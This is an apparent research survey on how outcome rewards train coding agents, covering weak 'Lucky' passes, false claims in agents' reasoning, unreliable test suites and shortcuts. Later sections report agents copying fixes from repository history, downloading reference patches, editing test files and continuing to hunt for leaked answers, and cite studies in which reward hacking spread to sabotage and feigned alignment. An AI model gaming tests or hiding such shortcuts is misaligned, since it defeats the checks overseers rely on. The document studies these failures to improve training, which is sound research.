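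An attempt of eighty turns also doesn't fit neatly into one class. An agent may hold a false belief at turn 12, correct it at turn 30 and repeat a useless command throughout. The calculation then has to be done for each habit separately, comparing attempts that contain it with attempts that don't. If the habit has little effect, this comparison needs many attempts. Suppose a habit appears in half of all attempts and lowers a pass rate of about 60% by two percentage points. This difference would reach twice its standard error only after roughly 9,600 attempts. At fifteen minutes each, the average in Du and colleagues' OpenHands run, that is 2,400 hours of agent time. With fewer attempts, training can easily reinforce the habit by chance, even though it does a little harm.

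## How often do coding agents pass the tests by an unsound process?

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, examined the steps coding agents took to produce passing patches and rated the process as weak in about one in ten passing attempts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked agents' written statements about the code and the task, and found false ones in 97% of passing attempts. The figures differ so much because an agent can take sensible steps while believing something false, and because most of its false statements never affect the patch.

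### Scoring an attempt against other passes

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 attempts by eight models at 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the OpenHands agent software. They kept the 47 tasks on which enough attempts passed to serve as a reference for the others. That left 1,815 attempts, of which 1,136 passed.

The method uses fixed rules, not a language model, to label each action as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on the agent's earlier actions. For example, opening a file is exploration at the start of an attempt but can count as verification once the agent has edited that file. Five software engineers and two language models also labelled 200 actions, and the rules matched their consensus 93.8% of the time.

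The method then merges five passing attempts at the same task into a graph called a prefix tree acceptor. Each path is one known way to reach a passing patch. Attempts share a path while their actions match and branch where they differ. Two actions match if, for example, they edit the same function, read overlapping lines of a file or run similar search commands. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the graph splits at the eighth action into two families of valid fixes, so the method can identify the step at which another agent departs from both and edits an unrelated file.

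Each attempt receives a score from 0 to 100 built from four signals:

$$f = 0.20\,\Phi_{\text{alignment}} + 0.15\,\Phi_{\text{coverage}} + 0.30\,\Phi_{\text{coherence}} + 0.35\,\Phi_{\text{timing}}.$$

Alignment measures how well the attempt follows the best-matching path in the graph. Coverage is the share of all the actions in the graph, on any path, that the attempt includes. For timing, the method cuts the attempt into thirds and compares the mix of exploration, editing and checking in each third with the reference. Coherence depends on the order of the agent's own actions:

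$$\Phi_{\text{coherence}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{forward moves}}{\text{forward moves} + \text{backward moves}} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{blind retries}}{\text{all moves}}\right).$$

Going from exploring to editing is a forward move, and going from checking back to exploring is a backward one. A blind retry repeats much the same action in the hope that it will work this time. An attempt with six forward moves, two backward moves and four moves within a stage scores 75 if it has no blind retries and 50 if it has four.

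Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and main cutoff that best separated passes from failures in a separate pilot set of 278 attempts. The cutoff was 46.4, on a version of the score that also gives ten points for passing. If a passing attempt scores below 47, a range more typical of failures, they call it a Lucky Pass. They sort the other passes into Solid and Ideal.

### About one pass in ten

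Of the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. Further rules divide the Lucky Passes into five kinds:

- In 42 brute-force passes, the agent tried one thing after another until something worked. These attempts averaged 36 actions, more than half of them wasted.
- In 41 passes, the agent appeared to make only part of the fix.
- In 19 passes, the agent made a quick edit, after three actions on average, and submitted it without running anything.
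- In 15 passes, the agent took a valid route that the reference graph did not contain.
- In 5 passes, all by GPT-4.1, the agent explored at great length. In one of them it had fixed a single line of the web framework Django and seen the tests pass, then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories.

| Model | Pass rate | Lucky share of passes | Most common kind of Lucky Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
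| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 0.5% | Valid alternative (1 of 1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 1.0% | Brute force (2 of 2) |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 4.1% | Brute force (2 of 3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7.6% | Partial fix (5 of 8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 15.3% | Partial fix (12 of 17) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 18.7% | Quick and unchecked (17 of 35) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 19.4% | Partial fix (14 of 30) |
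| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 23.2% | Brute force (18 of 26) |

A model's pass rate does not predict its Lucky rate well. GPT-4o solved the fewest tasks but usually worked in an orderly way when it did solve one. Opus 4.6 had the third-highest pass rate and the third-highest Lucky rate. The differences do not seem to come from some models solving easier tasks, because the models ranked in the same order by average quality score on the 22 tasks that all eight solved. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

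### Does a low score mean an unsound process?

In one of the brute-force passes, GPT-5.2-Codex fixed a deprecation warning that appeared when a user plotted empty data in matplotlib, a Python plotting library. The agent spent its first four steps searching `src/matplotlib`, although the code is in `lib/matplotlib`. It then found the right directory, read the relevant file, wrote a script that reproduced the problem and made a single correct edit. Afterward, it reran the script and tested some edge cases. The method classified 12 of the 18 steps as waste and scored the attempt's coherence at 20 out of 100.

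This agent wasted effort, but its result does not seem lucky. It began with a false belief about where the code was, dropped that belief before editing anything, and checked its fix. A valid but unusual solution can score just as badly. On a task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the same model reproduced the bug, fixed it and tested the fix, but scored 37 because few of its steps matched the reference.

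Across the whole collection, wasted steps have little to do with whether a pass is Lucky. The agent loops back to earlier work in 47.6% of Ideal passes and 18.0% of Lucky ones, because Ideal attempts tend to be longer and more thorough. Blind retries are about equally common in both, though they waste 11.4 steps in a Lucky Pass that contains them and 2.7 in an Ideal one. The method also flags missing verification in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but in a count by category, only 57 of the 122 (47%) contain no verification step. The flag presumably also covers attempts that checked less than the reference did.

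Sixteen of the Lucky Passes come from one faulty task, an issue in the web library `requests`. In at least one of them, the agent passed without editing the source code; it only wrote a script to reproduce the bug. The hidden tests must have passed on the original code, at least in that environment, so a pass on this task doesn't show that the agent fixed the bug. Excluding this task and the 15 valid alternatives would lower the Lucky rate to about 8%.

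The references are themselves passing attempts, and the method does not count behaviour as waste if it appears in a reference, so a bad habit that many passing attempts share can go uncounted. Sahoo and colleagues tested how much this matters by rebuilding the graphs. When they left out the attempts of whichever model they were scoring, the Lucky rate was 8.3%. When they also removed all Lucky Passes from the references, it rose to 9.2%, so poor references had hidden some poor attempts. The choice of which attempts to merge affected the rate most, while changing how similar two actions must be to count as the same had no effect.

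These checks all use the same cutoff. Most passes score between 50 and 75, not far above it, so a slightly higher cutoff would label many more of them Lucky. A randomly chosen pass outscores a randomly chosen failure about 77% of the time, so the score separates the two only moderately well. One in ten is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many passes look more like failures than like other passes, but only a rough estimate of how many agents reached a correct patch by unsound work.

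It could also be too low, because the score depends on the agent's actions and not on whether its beliefs were true. For example, the agent that blamed decimal rounding for the lost cent would probably score well.

### False statements in nearly every attempt

An agent can make errors and still succeed. Zhao, Li and colleagues studied 1,794 attempts at Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in *Failure as a Process* (2026). A language model drafted labels for the attempts, and human annotators confirmed them. Of the 610 successful attempts, 71% contained at least one error from which the agent recovered, usually within about five steps. In the failed attempts, the most common cause of the decisive error was an unverified assumption about the task or environment (30.7%).

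Wang and colleagues examined such assumptions one by one in 400 attempts by four open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and two from the Qwen family, at 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose patches often run to hundreds of lines. A language model extracted from each chain of thought every checkable factual claim about how the existing code behaves, what the task requires, where the code fails to meet those requirements, or how a fix would work. These claims made up only 18.5% of the reasoning text, but there were 76,537 of them, or about 191 per attempt.

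A second language model, working as an agent with access to evidence, then tested each claim. It supported 81.8%, refuted 11.2% and could not decide on the rest. Wang and colleagues checked the refuted claims in 40 attempts by hand and confirmed that 86.3% of them were false. This puts the share of false claims at 9.6% or more, because they did not look for false claims that the model had missed.

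Agents were wrong less often about the requirements than about the code. Of their claims about the requirements, 5.5% were refuted, compared with 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. The agents seldom invented functions or files. Their most common mistake was to misdescribe what real code does. In one attempt, a DeepSeek model added a validation method to a settings class and assumed the program would call it when loading settings. The program validates only the top-level sections, so it never called the method and accepted invalid settings.

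Of the 212 attempts that passed, 205 contained at least one false claim, and the two attempts with the most false claims, 128 each, both passed. Passing attempts averaged 17.9 false claims and failing attempts 25.2, mostly because failing attempts contained more claims of every kind. On the 38 tasks that some models solved and others did not, the share of claims that were false was 1.9 percentage points higher in failing attempts (95% interval −0.2 to 4.0).

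Many false claims do no harm because the agent discovers the mistake before it matters. One agent working on the web browser qutebrowser assumed that a version-number function treats 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, and corrected itself when its own check failed. Other false claims are harmless because they concern code that the patch doesn't rely on. A different agent wrote that all of the browser's site-specific workarounds have automatically generated names. One does not, but the workaround the agent was adding did, so the mistake didn't affect its patch. In a few passing attempts, a false claim left a defect that the tests did not cover.

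### Correcting a claim before submission

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the 188 failed attempts to find the false claims that mattered. For each attempt, they wrote an edit that made the failing patch pass, to pinpoint the defect. They then read the agent's full chain of thought for key claims, meaning false claims whose correction would have given the agent a chance to avoid the defect. They found 182 key claims, with at least one in 127 of the 188 attempts (67.6%). Only about one in 26 of the false claims in failed attempts was key.

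They tested each link by replaying the attempt up to the moment before submission, then correcting one key claim in a message to the agent and asking it to revise its patch. In a repair of the automation tool Ansible, for example, the agent had believed that every failed lookup of a firewall rule must be followed by a check on whether the rule's chain exists. Only user-defined chains need that check. After being told this, the agent removed the check for built-in chains, and its patch passed.

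In 162 of the 182 replays (89.0%), the agent fixed the defect linked to the claim. It changed a median of 13 lines, in patches with a median length of 101 lines. But only 34 replays passed more tests than before, and only 21 (11.5%) resolved the task. Correcting all the key claims of an attempt in one message resolved 22 of the 188 failures, which would raise the average success rate from 53.0% to 58.5%.

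The gap between 89.0% and 11.5% has two main causes. First, many patches had other defects. In the attempts with key claims, the fixes linked to those claims made up on average only 40.1% of the lines that needed changing. Second, the tests often did not exercise the behaviour that the agent had repaired. In the forum software NodeBB, for example, an agent had to reserve certain tags for privileged users. It wrote, "Should system tags be case-sensitive? Probably exact", and never checked. NodeBB converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could create the reserved tag "locked" by typing LOCKED. Fixing this did not improve the patch's test results.

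Wang and colleagues go a little too far in taking the replays as confirmation that the false claims caused the defects. A message that corrects a key claim also directs the agent to the relevant part of its patch, and the replays included no control message, such as one that named the same part of the code without correcting anything. The researchers also knew the right fix when they chose the claims, and those who chose the claims also judged whether the new patch contained that fix. The replays do show that the agents could repair these defects once they had the right information, which suggests that a wrong belief, rather than a lack of skill, had stopped them.

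In the other 61 failures, no false claim led directly to a defect. Some of these agents reasoned correctly and then made mistakes while editing. One wrote a patch file by hand and declared 77 lines where there were 81. This mistake cut off the end of a source file and broke the build, and checking the agent's reasoning would not have caught it.

### Penalising every false claim

Wang and colleagues suggest that verified claims could serve as process rewards, since an attempt contains many claims but only one test result. Their counts are evidence against the simplest version, a fixed penalty for each false claim. The checker refuted 17.9 claims in the average passing attempt and 25.2 in the average failed one, so a passing attempt would receive about 70% of the penalty given to a failed one. Few of the penalized claims would be linked to a defect. Of the roughly 25 refutations in an average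 failed attempt, fewer than one would concern such a claim, and three or four would be wrong, given the checker's measured precision.

A model could most easily avoid such penalties by writing fewer checkable claims. Penalising the share of false claims instead of the number would reward restating the requirements, which agents seldom get wrong, over working out what the code does. For example, a reward based on the share of true claims would have favoured Qwen3.8's predecessor, which solved 44 of the 100 tasks, over Qwen3.8, which solved 61. The share of refuted claims rose from 9.8% for the predecessor to 12.0% for Qwen3.8, and most of the increase came from Qwen3.8 writing far more about how the existing code behaves.

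A useful reward would have to pick out the false claims that the final patch still depends on. Wang and colleagues propose checking whether the patch builds on a claim and whether the agent revised that claim in response to later evidence, but they leave this to future work. They also searched for key claims only in failed attempts, so the number of passing patches that depend on a false belief, as the decimal-rounding patch does, remains unmeasured.

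### What an outcome reward would reinforce

Neither study trained a model. They describe the attempts that an outcome reward would have to choose between, and the earlier comparison of pass rates gives some idea of which habits it would favour. Sahoo and colleagues report how common five wasteful habits are among passes and failures, and from these figures one can work out the pass rates:

| Habit | Pass rate with the habit | Pass rate without it |
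|---|---|---|
| Inspecting files outside every known solution | 52% | 63% |
| Going round in cycles | 56% | 67% |
| Falling back to earlier work | 62% | 63% |
| Blind retries | 63% | 62% |
| Redundant steps | 64% | 61% |

Based on these numbers, an outcome reward would discourage cycling and searching in the wrong places but do almost nothing about blind retries. However, the figures pool eight models and 47 tasks, while GRPO compares attempts by one model at one task. If stronger models retry more, for instance, retrying could make each model less likely to pass without this showing in the pooled rates.

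Sahoo and colleagues describe an experiment that would test the effect of weak passes directly: fine-tune one model on passing attempts with high scores, fine-tune a copy on an equal number chosen at random, and compare the two on new tasks. They have not run it. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, ran something close. They started with 32,161 passing attempts by a large Qwen model and scored each one on five points:

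- whether the agent inspected the repository before its first edit and ran a check after its last
- how often its tool calls succeeded
- whether it ever repeated the same call twice in a row
- whether it had copied the fix from the repository's version history
- whether its patch stayed about as small as the developer's

They kept the best-scoring 10% of attempts, spread over different types of issue. A language model then graded each stretch of an attempt, and three smaller models were trained to imitate only the stretches with good grades. All three solved more tasks than copies trained on the full set, by up to 24.2% in relative terms on SWE-bench Verified and 12.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The three models also beat copies trained on a random 10%.

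The quality of an attempt therefore seems to affect how well a model learns from copying it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from better conduct, because the selection also favoured small patches and varied issues, and the models skipped the poorly graded stretches. The result also does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because a model that only imitates passing attempts never learns from failed attempts with the same bad habits.

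## How often do the tests reward a wrong patch or a shortcut?

In the training collections that researchers audited in 2026, 2% to 26% of the passing patches they examined were wrong, depending largely on how they defined "wrong". In one collection, more than half of the tasks had a test that rejected at least one correct patch. Agents can also pass without working on the bug, for example by copying the fix from the repository's history.

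### Accepting wrong patches and rejecting right ones

A user of Pillow, a Python image library, reported that a function for inverting images crashes on pure black-and-white ones. The only test that decides the reward calls the function on such an image but doesn't check the result. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a patch that returns the image unchanged therefore earns full reward.

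Tests can also reject a correct patch. Another issue, in Microsoft's Azure Linux agent, is about an option missing from the program's help text. A patch that adds the option to the printed text fixes this but gets no reward, because the test also requires the function that prints the text to return it, a requirement that isn't in the issue.

A task is usually added to a training collection after its tests have been run on only the original code and the reference patch, which is normally the developer's own fix. These runs show that an agent can earn the reward, but not whether the tests reject some correct patches or accept some wrong ones.

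### Audits of passing patches

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that had already served as training data. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, so each reference patch undoes the inserted bug. Its makers trained a coding agent by imitation on 5,016 passing trajectories, which they then released. Rajan took one trajectory per task from 12 repositories and left out patches identical to the reference. For each task, a language model wrote a script that called the changed code on several inputs, and Rajan compared its results under the agent's patch with those under the reference patch.

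Of 873 patches with a usable comparison, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Two correct fixes can order or format their output differently, so a language model reviewed the 169 cases and classified 60 of them (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. A second model marked 56 of those 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. The share of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must mark a patch as wrong, and 10.5% if either one is enough. No person labelled any of the cases.

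One of the wrong patches handles only the exact path the test checks. Another removes security checks from a login service, and a third loads 400 of the 589 language definitions it should load. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch, so the reference isn't always a reliable standard either.

The same procedure on R2E-Gym, a collection built from real code changes, found wrong fixes in 26 of 485 patches (5.4%). In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, released in October 2026, it found them in 9 of 384 (2.3%).

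Zhang and colleagues found a much higher rate in SWE-Gym, where they counted 484 of 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9-billion-parameter model (26.1%) as wrong. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models from different companies labeled it wrong and a script confirmed the error. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference patch but a different output on the agent's patch, which shows that the agent's patch broke something that used to work. For another 37.3% of the patches, at least one model did not label the patch correct, but no script confirmed an error. Two of the researchers read 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed on 10 of them and the other on 12.

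These two audits cover largely different errors, so neither figure measures all wrong patches. Rajan reviewed only differences on inputs that the issue describes, so a patch that fixed the reported case but broke something else would usually escape review. Zhang and colleagues counted only newly broken behaviour, so they missed incomplete fixes. The patches also came from different agents and different kinds of task.

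### Audits of whole test suites

Zhang and colleagues also looked for tests that reject correct patches. The two language models checked the fail-to-pass tests and flagged every check that might do so. For each flagged check, the models' coding agents wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference in the flagged detail, then ran the tests on it. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected at least one of these patches that a model had rated reasonable. About half of these cases involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Others required an exact message or function name not given in the issue.

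Two of the researchers read 45 flagged checks without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository determined what the check required, so the 55% may be somewhat too high. The problem was most common on tasks that looked hard. In a training sample, the 9-billion-parameter model never solved some tasks in eight attempts, and 74% of these had a test with this problem that the researchers could not repair. The share was 20% among tasks the model solved sometimes.

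Liu and colleagues checked whether test suites accept wrong patches or reject correct ones, using 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym and two other collections. All the tasks had passed the usual admission check. A language model with access to the reference patch wrote plausible but wrong patches, as well as correct patches that differed from the reference, and scored them with the program that computes the training reward. The suite accepted a wrong patch on 5,351 tasks (30.0%) and rejected a correct one on 3,143 (17.6%). On another 1,233 tasks, the tests were sound but the issue left out a reasonable requirement, which the model added to the issue.

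Scale-SWE had the highest share of loose test suites, at 35.5%. A language model wrote each of its issues from the tests, which ensures that the issue mentions what the tests check but doesn't help the tests reject a wrong patch.

| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, SWE-smith | Passing patches, other than copies of the reference, that were wrong on a case in the issue | 60 of 873 (6.9%) |
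| Rajan, R2E-Gym | The same | 26 of 485 (5.4%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Distinct passing patches that broke working behaviour | 484 of 1,854 (26.1%) |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-Gym | Tasks that rejected a reasonable patch | 1,091 of 2,001 (55%) |
| Liu and colleagues, three collections | Tasks that accepted a deliberately wrong patch | 5,351 of 17,861 (30.0%) |
| Liu and colleagues, three collections | Tasks that rejected a deliberately different correct patch | 3,143 of 17,861 (17.6%) |

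A test suite can accept wrong patches even if agents rarely submit them. On the benchmark DeepSWE 1.1 (not the training recipe of the same name), Rajan had a model try to pass each task's tests with a wrong patch, once without seeing the tests and once with them. It succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Models dismissed most of those differences in two rounds of review, and Rajan confirmed only 12 of the 1,344 patches (0.9%) as wrong. TestJack, another 2026 audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on this benchmark under a different rule. Much of the gap between 0.9% and 43.5% may therefore come from how readily each audit treats a difference as an error.

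The number of loose test suites found also depends on how hard someone searches for wrong patches that pass. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference 22.4% of the time, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 57.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples many attempts and reinforces whatever passes, so agents can learn to exploit a gap that they rarely use at first.

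### What the errors do to training

Random test errors mainly weaken the reward. The earlier formulas for sound and unsound reasoning also apply to correct and wrong patches. If half of the patches are correct and the tests are perfect, the mean advantage is +1 for correct patches and −1 for wrong ones. If the tests instead accept 80% of correct patches and 25% of wrong ones, the mean advantages shrink to about +0.55 and −0.55, so training still favours correct patches, but less strongly.

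Real test suites make the same errors every time, so a model can learn them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira and colleagues, 2026), cited by Zhang and colleagues, studied such systematic errors and found that rejecting correct answers mainly delays learning, while accepting wrong ones can stall it or make it collapse.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in an earlier pair of experiments on competitive programming, reported in *AceReason-Nemotron*. In one, they added problems with unreliable tests to the training set, including some whose official solution failed. The model stopped improving at a lower level, perhaps because it had learned to avoid correct algorithms. In the other, they added problems with weak tests, and accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs or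 to write programs that were too slow. They did not test either explanation separately, and the added problems may have differed from the originals in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues traced which test errors affect the policy in repository work. Tasks that had an overly strict test and that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups of attempts in training, but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed results. The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, so these tasks mostly wasted computing time. Tasks with an overly strict test were more harmful when the model sometimes solved them, and these made up 19.5% of the groups with mixed results.

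In one of these tasks, the agent must add a warning to pandas for when users pass data in an outdated way, but the issue does not give the wording. The hidden test requires the developer's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed. Four others failed on the wording alone. The update therefore favoured reproducing the developer's text, which the model had presumably seen in pre-training, over equally good fixes. In a task from another library, 30 of 40 attempts made the requested change but received no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed a second function that was not mentioned in the issue.

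To measure the effect on the trained model, Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on sets of 512 tasks. The first set came from the original collection. The second contained audited tasks of matching difficulty, with overly strict ones repaired or removed. The third was the first set with the tasks that the model never solved replaced, a common filter that is easy to apply.

| Training tasks | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-bench Pro |
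|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

The results are averages over three runs, on tasks from repositories the model had not trained on. Training on the audited tasks gave gains of 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points over training on the original ones. The lightweight filter gave no overall gain, because it removed 40% of the overly strict tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups they produced.

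Rejecting correct patches seems to have lowered the model's final score as well as delaying learning. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the model trained on the original collection peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and then fell to 48.0%, while the model trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. However, the audited set also replaced impossible tasks with hard but solvable ones, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of removing misleading rewards.

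### Passing without solving the task

Some shortcuts produce a correct patch, so better tests would not catch them. If the training environment contains the repository's later history, an agent can find the developer's fix there and copy it. This teaches the agent to look up the answer, which it cannot do for a new bug.

Du and colleagues measured several shortcuts and faults in their training environment before adding defences:

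| Shortcut or fault | Frequency before defences | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the repository's history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history during the attempt and restore it for grading |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Block network access with a control that the agent can't change |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
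| The grader itself applies the reference patch | 2.5% | Remove the task |

The last row describes a fault in the environment, where the agent's work no longer determines the result. Du and colleagues caution that their defences cover only the problems they saw and may not stop other exploits.

Liu and colleagues saw one of these shortcuts spread while training a 9-billion-parameter model with the repository's history exposed. The share of attempts that looked into the repository's future versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. These attempts earned 0.30 more reward on average than the others, so the spread fits the earlier calculation for a shortcut that passes more often than honest work. The program that removes the history can fail without stopping the run, and in an earlier run the team discovered only after 240 steps that this defence was missing.

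The same leak inflates test scores. Liu and colleagues ran a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro with access to the history and network, and it passed 39. It used a shortcut in 19 of the attempts. Without access to either, it passed 30, and the researchers found no successful shortcuts.

Models may still look for routes to a leaked answer after those routes are closed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, and some tried more specialised searches when the first ones failed. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, and models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. Gui argues that they learned this habit in training environments that did leak answers. The spread that Liu and colleagues measured makes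 this plausible, but Gui studied the models after training and so could not show where the habit came from.

### Does reward hacking spread to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also become less trustworthy elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments that Anthropic had used. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt to sabotage code, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

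Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Because the researchers had first taught the model about cheating, the experiment shows that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

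Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, asked whether teaching a model good principles beforehand would protect it when later training rewarded cheating. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to follow written rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained this model, and a copy that hadn't been taught the rules, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the result with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

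On one set of these tasks, the copy without the rules went from cheating 3% of the time to 38%. The models with the rules also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the rules during this training did not reduce their cheating. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the copy's. But on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments, the models that had learned the rules still cheated less than the copy.

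Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Jose and Stastny in which documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent cheating from spreading to wider misbehaviour once a model had learned to hack. Telling a model during training that cheating is allowed may therefore work differently from giving it documents with that message. None of these experiments tested honest mistakes that happen to pass. A model rewarded for the one-cent patch might become careless about unusual inputs, but these experiments provide no evidence that it would become deceptive.

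### Stronger tests

A developer can keep the outcome reward and strengthen the tests that determine it, as the extra test with 1,001 cents would for the invoice bug. Liu and colleagues had a language model try to strengthen the 5,351 loose test suites in their audit, and it succeeded with 4,909. One of the wrong patches was for doccmd, a tool that runs commands on code in documentation files. The patch looked only for two common file types and ignored the user's settings. It fails the new tests because they include a file type that the user has chosen.

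They then trained the same starting model twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests did better on SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint they compared. After 200 steps it solved 59.1% of the tasks, more than the other model solved at any checkpoint up to step 350. It also mastered fewer of its training tasks, as expected when wrong patches no longer pass. They trained each version only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

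Zhang and colleagues found no clear gain from a similar change. They added 493 tests to 143 of their 512 audited tasks, and the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. Over three runs, training with the new tests gave results 0.1 percentage points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training without them. Both differences were well within the normal variation between runs. The policy trained with the new tests was hardly better at passing them than the policy trained without them.

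The two results are compatible. Every task in Liu and colleagues' experiment started with a loose test suite, while Zhang and colleagues strengthened the tests for only 28% of their tasks, and their tests still accepted most wrong patches. Benchmark scores may also understate the benefit of stronger tests, because the benchmarks' own tests accept some wrong patches, so an agent that stopped writing such patches would not necessarily score higher.

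Writing a good additional test is difficult. In Rajan's first attempt at repairs, the reference patch failed 65 of 105 usable tests written by a language model, often because the test contained a simple coding mistake. Using such tests as a reward would mean rejecting correct patches instead of rewarding wrong ones. A second model judged whether the wrong patch would fail each test, but only 31 of the 61 positive verdicts that Rajan could check by running the tests were right. A repair should therefore count only if the reference patch passes the new test and the wrong patch fails it. With that requirement, Rajan later obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the SWE-smith data.

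Rewriting the issue can be enough to fix the problem of an overly strict test. One task in Zhang and colleagues' audit required an exact error message. After they added a sentence to the issue stating the message, the starting model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from none. This works when the missing detail is something a user could reasonably ask for. If the test requires a private function name, adding it to the issue would only teach the agent to copy the developer's design.

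### Judging the result without running tests

Another option is to train a model to judge whether an attempt solved the issue. *SWE-RM* (2025) introduced such a reward model for coding agents. It gives a graded score without running any tests, so it can score tasks that have no usable tests and distinguish between attempts that the tests would score equally.

A natural way to evaluate a judge that scores patches is to let an agent make several attempts and see how often the judge picks a correct one. *SWE-RM* found that two judges that did this almost equally well could give very different results as training rewards. Picking a patch depends only on which attempt scores highest, but training uses the scores of all the attempts.

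Suppose an agent writes two correct and two wrong patches for the invoice bug, and two judges score them as follows:

| Patch | Score from judge A | Advantage | Score from judge B | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.50 |
| Correct | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.3 | −1.27 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.6 | +0.12 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.5 | −0.35 |

Both judges pick the same correct patch. When used as rewards in GRPO, however, judge B's scores strongly discourage the other correct patch and slightly encourage a wrong one. *SWE-RM* therefore recommends also measuring how accurately a judge separates correct attempts from wrong ones and whether its scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the attempts scored 0.8 are correct.

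Graded scores can also favor some wrong patches over others when tests would not. If all eight patches in a group are wrong, a test-based reward gives each an advantage of zero. A judge might score them between 0.10 and 0.14, and dividing by the small standard deviation would turn those differences into advantages as large as those between correct and wrong patches. The agent would then learn whatever made one wrong patch score slightly higher than another.

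## Can the software environment show which steps helped?

A coding agent's training environment can provide more information than a single score for the finished patch. The training system can run the tests after each edit to detect what the edit repaired or broke. It can also return the repository to an earlier state and let the agent try a different action. Both approaches get their evidence by running code, so no person or second model has to grade the steps.

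### Rewarding changes in progress

Reward shaping means adding rewards for progress towards a goal, and it can easily go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for progress towards its destination. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward over and over. Similarly, a coding agent that earned a point for every test it repaired could repeatedly break and repair the same test.

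Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that do not come from a potential. A potential Φ is a function that gives each state a number, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is the change in potential,

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

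where γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, an agent that moves from a potential of 0.3 to 0.7 earns 0.4, and it loses the 0.4 if it goes back. Over an attempt of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

An agent that goes in a circle ends at the potential where it started, so the circle earns nothing.

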